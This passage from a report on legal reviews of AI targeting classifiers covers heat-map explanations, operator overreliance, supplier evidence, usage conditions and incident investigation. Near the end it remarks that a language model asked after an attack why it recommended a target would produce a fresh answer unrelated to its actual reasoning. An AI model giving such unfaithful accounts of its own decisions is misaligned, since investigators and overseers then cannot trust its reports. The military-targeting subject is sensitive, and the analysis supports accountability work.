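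The same exercises can show whether explanations belong on the operator's screen. Suppose 20 operators each judge 10 false alarms with a heat map and 10 comparable ones without it. If they accept 140 of the 200 false alarms with the map and 100 of the 200 without it, the map has raised overreliance from 50 to 70 percent. The 95 percent interval for the increase is about 11 to 29 percentage points, perhaps somewhat wider because each operator made 20 judgments. The instructors would also need to count how many correct alarms the operators accepted, since the map might have helped them accept more of those. With a result like this, the force should normally leave the map off the screen during attacks, even if operators like it and engineers still use it to look for faults.

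## Writing explanation evidence into the review

No published legal review seems to use a tested explanation of a targeting model as evidence, although classified reviews may. States have published some guidance, which tends to call for AI that people can explain or trace but leaves reviewers to decide what evidence would show that a system meets this standard.

### National guidance

Australia has been unusually open about its review procedure. In the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force described a "functional review" that Australia had added to its internal guide. Lawyers still check whether any rule bans the weapon or its effects, as in a traditional review, but they also examine each software task that targeting law regulates, such as telling military vehicles from civilian ones. For each task, they identify the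 rule and the standard of compliance, and testers try the software in realistic scenarios with varied terrain and weather. The lawyers also look for problems with reliability, predictability and explainability that create legal risk. Australia planned to trial the functional review for one to two years.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires AI to be explainable, which it defines partly as a traceable relationship between inputs and outputs. Testers could show this by altering images and recording the resulting scores. The policy also requires staff to seek early legal advice on whether AI in a weapon system needs an Article 36 review. But it does not require anyone to give the lawyer the evidence of explainability.

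The British guidance has a similar gap. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) examined JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's guidance on AI. The guidance's section on law and ethics has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and its passages on assurance (showing that a system is fit for use) do not mention law. JSP 936 does require an analysis of how well each group that deals with a system needs to understand it, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for explanations.

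The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added ethical principles for new weapons programmes and a decision flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. It was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published.

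None of these states is publicly known to require faithfulness tests or planted-fault trials for a legal review. A reviewer who wants such evidence will probably have to specify it, preferably before the state signs a contract.

### What to demand from the developer

| Evidence | What the file should contain | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | A fingerprint of the weights, the cut-off for an alarm, and the software that prepares the images | A change in any of these can change the alarms |
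| Explanation method and settings | The method, what replaced hidden parts of the image, the layer, the number of runs, and how testers chose the images | Different settings can reverse the conclusion |
| Faithfulness tests | The measure, chosen in advance, and all the results | A convincing explanation may not match the model |
| Planted-fault detection rates | The share of faulty models that auditors caught, the share of sound ones they wrongly flagged, and the kinds of fault | Without both rates, nobody knows what a clean result is worth |
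| Follow-up behavioural tests | Error rates with their intervals, and the number of different vehicles, places and days | These tests measure the danger directly |
| Who ran each test | The testers' employer, their access to the model, and what they knew beforehand | A seller has reasons to choose favourable tests |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that a standard program computes from the weights file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so the reviewer can check that the model in the weapon is the one the testers examined. The cut-off needs a separate entry because lowering it produces more alarms from the same weights.

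A manufacturer can mislead a reviewer by choosing which explanations to submit. Suppose it makes heat maps for 500 alarms, and 100 of the maps highlight the ground. It could submit only 20 of the other 400. If the reviewer's advisers had picked 20 alarms at random, there would have been only about a 1 percent chance (0.8²⁰) that none of the maps highlighted the ground. The reviewer's side should therefore choose the images, even if the manufacturer has to run the software. Buchan quotes a warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality" that turn out to be wrong.

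The reviewer has to connect each finding to an expected use and a legal rule. For the invented classifier, the reviewer might write that heat maps suggested a reliance on bare ground, and that in a later test with 600 photographs the classifier raised false alarms for 20 percent of civilian vehicles on such ground. The force expects to use the classifier in a district where half the civilian vehicles stand on bare ground. Relying on its alarms there would make it much harder for commanders to comply with the rules on distinction and precautions, so the reviewer restricts the classifier's use. This conclusion would still hold if the heat maps were wrong, because it depends on the photographs. If a finding in favour of the weapon depends on an explanation alone, the reviewer should record that and give the finding little weight.

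The law does not specify an acceptable error rate. Sari and Evans note that there is no agreement on whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A reviewer should not treat the classifier's score as that probability, since the toy model gave a farm truck on bare ground a score of 0.95. It is more useful to set a limit on the number of civilian vehicles the classifier would flag in the expected area of use, and to explain why that limit is acceptable given the other checks before an attack.

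### Secrecy and control by suppliers

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether reviewers demand any of this. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) acknowledged that states had published little about how they buy and review weapons. Buchan accepts that there are legitimate security reasons for secrecy, but thinks it can make some reviews less thorough than others and lead people to doubt whether states conduct them properly. A state could publish its checklist but not its results, so that reviewers elsewhere could use it and an enemy would learn nothing about a particular weapon.

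Suppliers control much of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja note in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that contracts, as well as trade secrets, can be a barrier to sharing it. Sari and Evans point out that companies have no duty to ensure that their products comply with the law of armed conflict. A ministry that raises legal requirements late may therefore have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Assaad and Dorsey recommend in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that states make proof of compliance a condition of purchase.

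Even if the supplier keeps the weights secret, the state's testers can photograph vehicles and count alarms as long as they can run the classifier. Planted-fault trials are harder to arrange because someone has to train faulty copies, which usually requires the supplier's training images and software. The supplier could train the copies while a state official decides at random which ones get the biased images. The auditors should work for neither the supplier nor that official's team, so that nobody can tell them which copies are faulty.

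The state may also want to keep secrets from the supplier, such as where it plans to use the classifier. It could then ask the supplier for tests in a range of landscapes, or have its own staff run the tests that would reveal the plan. If neither side will share what the other needs, the reviewer has to decide with less evidence. If technical experts must satisfy the reviewer, as Buchan holds, having less evidence is a reason for tighter conditions or refusal.

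### The possible decisions

A reviewer can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse it. A reviewer who had only the original test result of 6 false alarms in 3,000 might have approved the classifier without conditions, and the force could then have taken it to the farming district. Unconditional approval requires evidence from the whole range of expected uses, which few targeting models are likely to have.

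Approval with conditions is probably the most common sensible outcome. Buchan quotes the form of words in Australia's guide, under which use of the weapon is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". The conditions have to address the fault that testers found. Buchan's three examples would have very different effects on the bare-ground problem:

- **Defensive use only.** This might reduce the number of attacks, but the classifier would make the same mistakes. If it guarded a base surrounded by dirt tracks, it could still flag farm trucks that drove past.
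- **Stable and predictable environments.** This fits the fault better. Suppose a port has 20,000 civilian vehicles, of which 1 percent stand on bare ground. The classifier would raise about 40 false alarms among those 200 vehicles, compared with about 2,000 in the farming district. But if 1,000 drivers parked in a field on market day, it would raise about 200 more, so someone has to keep checking that the environment is still stable.
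- **Direct human control.** A person would have to check every alarm. In the farming district, 2,000 false alarms would take about 11 hours to check at 20 seconds each and 333 hours at 10 minutes each. If operators wrongly accepted half of them, as in the earlier example of overreliance, they would approve 1,000 civilian vehicles as targets.

A reviewer could ban the use of this classifier for vehicles on bare ground and require a second source of information before any attack elsewhere. The ban should name the surfaces it covers, as in "do not use for vehicles on soil, sand or gravel", because each operator would have to guess what "use with caution on unsuitable surfaces" means.

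The reviewer could also postpone the decision and ask for more evidence, since Article 36 applies during development. This works best if the reviewer specifies in advance which result would be good enough. The developer could add images of military vehicles on roads and civilian vehicles on dirt, then retrain the classifier. Testers would then need new photographs of different vehicles in different places, because a classifier trained on the first 600 photographs might do well on those by memorising them.

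Suppose the retrained classifier raises 2 false alarms on 600 new photographs of civilian vehicles on bare ground, a rate of 0.33 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 0.04 to 1.2 percent. The farming district has 10,000 civilian vehicles on bare ground, so the reviewer would expect about 33 false alarms from them instead of 2,000. If the rate for the other 10,000 vehicles is 0.2 percent, those would add about 20 more.

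This would be a good reason to lift the ban on bare ground. But with 53 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones, nearly three in four alarms would still be wrong, so the reviewer should keep requiring a second source. Testers should also check that the retrained classifier still detects military vehicles and has not learned another spurious cue, such as the camera used for the new training images.

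Refusal would be appropriate if retraining failed and the force had no realistic use for the classifier away from bare ground. It could also be appropriate if the supplier would not agree to the tests needed to decide whether conditions would work. The refusal would apply only to this version and its expected use.

A finding that the weapon is lawful does not oblige the state to buy it. Goussac and Liivoja explain in their Lieber Institute post that decision-makers also receive technical, operational, policy and ethical advice. That advice can justify rejecting a lawful weapon, but it should not override a finding that the expected use is unlawful. Even after an opaque classifier had passed its legal review, a minister could therefore turn it down because a slightly less accurate one was easier to check.

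### When an explanation expires

An explanation is no longer valid evidence once it stops describing the model or the way the force uses it. Retraining is the clearest case, but a new camera, a different cut-off or a new theatre of war can make the evidence unreliable even if the weights stay the same. The review file should list these events and name someone who has to report them.

Lawyers do not always have to repeat the review when an explanation expires. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. For example, software that defended a state's own networks would need a new review if the state modified it to attack the enemy's networks, but an AI-enabled drone would not need one just because engineers made it smaller and lighter to save fuel.

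Some changes to a model are harder to classify. For example, rounding the classifier's weights so that it runs on a smaller chip can move some scores across the cut-off, even though the change seems as harmless as making the drone lighter. Technical staff should rerun the stored tests, including those on bare ground, and tell the reviewer if the error rates fall outside the range in the file. This would catch many material changes without a full legal review after every update.

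Australia reviews a weapon throughout its life. Copeland's Lieber Institute post describes three stages: lawyers inform designers of the state's obligations, determine whether the weapon is lawful before the force uses it in war, then monitor whether it remains lawful in service. Buchan rejects the idea that AI weapons must undergo continuous review, which seems persuasive as a reading of the word "new" in Article 36. Australia's approach is still safer in practice, because a weapon's surroundings can change even if the weapon does not. If floods covered the port's roads with mud, the classifier would become unreliable even though nobody had modified it. Buchan's approach could deal with this too, but only if the conditions already covered mud and someone was checking for it.

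People can also change what a system is for. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, an American video analysis tool that operators later adapted for targeting. They argue that such a shift can require a new review. An explanation of how Maven finds objects in video might have remained accurate, but it would not have answered the legal questions about using the results to choose targets.

A change in the law can have a similar effect. Buchan thinks a state must conduct a new review when its international obligations change. If a future treaty limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, the tests of the classifier would still be valid, but the reviewer would have to check whether it also flags farm trucks carrying ammunition, which are not military by nature.

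Weapons that keep learning in the field are the hardest to review. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider the traditional review method insufficient for autonomous weapons. Assaad and Dorsey say that one review before deployment is no longer enough for models that change afterwards, and that states may need to repeat reviews. But Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and if lawyers only examine new behaviour after the weapon has learned it, they may be too late to do that.

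Repeated reviews can solve this problem only if each one covers everything the weapon could reasonably learn before the next. That requires limits on what it may learn. For example, a weapon might be allowed to learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, but not to fire closer to civilians than the last review assumed. Any learning that increased the risk to civilians would need a new review, but learning to aim better within the same limits might not.

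Explanations would be very difficult to keep up to date for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. If 50 units each updated their own copy of the classifier every night, there would be 1,500 versions after 30 days. If the classifiers learned from operators' decisions, they could also learn operators' errors, because each false alarm that an operator accepted would become a mislabeled training image. A more manageable rule would be to collect images in the field, retrain one model at home, and test and review it before sending it to any unit. The force would adapt more slowly, but the reviewer would know which model it was using.

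### Instructions for commanders

The conditions reviewers set protect civilians only if they reach the people who use the weapon. Buchan wants states to include these conditions in rules of engagement and operating procedures, and describes the review as a way to inform commanders as well as screen weapons. Buchan also quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting, where several participants said that users and their legal advisers need to know the conditions for which lawyers reviewed a weapon. Knowing these would help them recognise when they need a new review.

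In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, Kwik (2026) lists bad communication as one possible result of applying abstract legal norms to complicated systems. A weapon's evaluators have to decide what to tell developers and what limits to set for operators. For the classifier, developers need the photographs and the error rates, while operators mainly need to know where not to use it.

A commander does not have to repeat the tests. Sari and Evans argue that commanders can rely on the work of developers, testers and reviewers, but must have enough reassurance that the system works consistently with the law. Without that, they write, launching an attack on its recommendation would be "no better than flipping a coin". An instruction that gives a brief reason is therefore better than a bare prohibition. For the original classifier, it could read:

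> These instructions apply only to version 3 and end when the software changes. Do not use the system for vehicles on soil, sand or gravel, where it wrongly flagged one in five civilian vehicles in tests. Elsewhere, do not attack on an alarm alone. The system has not been tested in snow, so ask before using it there.

Instructions may also need to limit how fast analysts work. Assaad and Dorsey think that the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, and that the problem is mainly how forces use them and the large number of targets they generate. A reviewer could set a minimum time for checking each target, or a maximum number of targets per analyst each day. If an operation could not meet those limits, the commander would need more analysts or fewer targets.

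Units should practise with the instructions before they deploy. Instructors can include farm trucks on gravel among the practice images and check whether operators refuse to use the classifier on them. If many operators forget, the reviewer may need to replace the written condition with a technical one, such as software that blocks alarms in areas mapped as unpaved.

Responsibility for the weapon will also pass from one official to another. The Australian Department of Defence requires the accountable officer to document and communicate a system's risks, limitations and controls before handing over responsibility. If the handover file includes the original tests as well as the short instruction, the next officer can tell whether a proposed change affects the reason for the restriction.

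### Records for an investigation

Australia's policy also lists post-incident reviews as a control measure. After a wrongful attack, investigators have to find out why the model raised the alarm and why people acted on it. Stored explanations can help answer both questions.

To judge the commander, investigators need to know what information was available at the time. Sari and Evans explain that the proportionality rule depends on what those who planned or decided on the attack expected, based on reasonable use of that information, and not on the actual outcome. The system should therefore save exactly what the operator saw, including any heat map, warning or written reason. The original heat map is evidence of what the operator was told even if it was false, and a more accurate one computed later cannot replace it.

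To explain the alarm, investigators need the original image, the score, the cut-off and the exact model version. They can then rerun the classifier and compute new explanations. The images take little storage. An uncompressed image of 200 by 200 pixels takes up about 120 kilobytes, so 10,000 alarms would need about 1.2 gigabytes. But the state must also keep every version of the weights it has used, or persuade the supplier to do so.

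New explanations can produce a tidy but false account, because investigators already know how the attack ended and can try different methods until one fits. Suppose the classifier flagged a farm truck with a long pole on its roof, standing in a dirt yard. One heat map highlights the pole and another highlights the dirt. The force might prefer the first, because mistaking a pole for a gun barrel looks excusable, whereas the review had warned about dirt. A critic might choose the second because it makes the mistake look less excusable.

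The reviewer can reduce this risk by specifying in the original file which explanation methods and settings investigators will use after an incident. Investigators should report all the results and test each account by altering the image. If the truck scored 0.93 in the attack, still scores 0.92 with the pole removed, and scores 0.10 with the ground changed to asphalt, the ground was almost certainly decisive. If both changes lower the score substantially, investigators should report that both the pole and the ground mattered.

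If the system includes a language model, investigators need the saved text and settings so that they can remove individual facts and check whether the recommendation changes. They should not rely only on asking the model afterwards why it recommended the target, because it would generate a new answer that might have little to do with how it produced the recommendation.

Even a correct explanation of the alarm would not explain why an officer used the classifier in a dirt yard when the instructions prohibited it. Investigators would have to find out whether the officer had received the instructions, had trained with them and had enough time to follow them.
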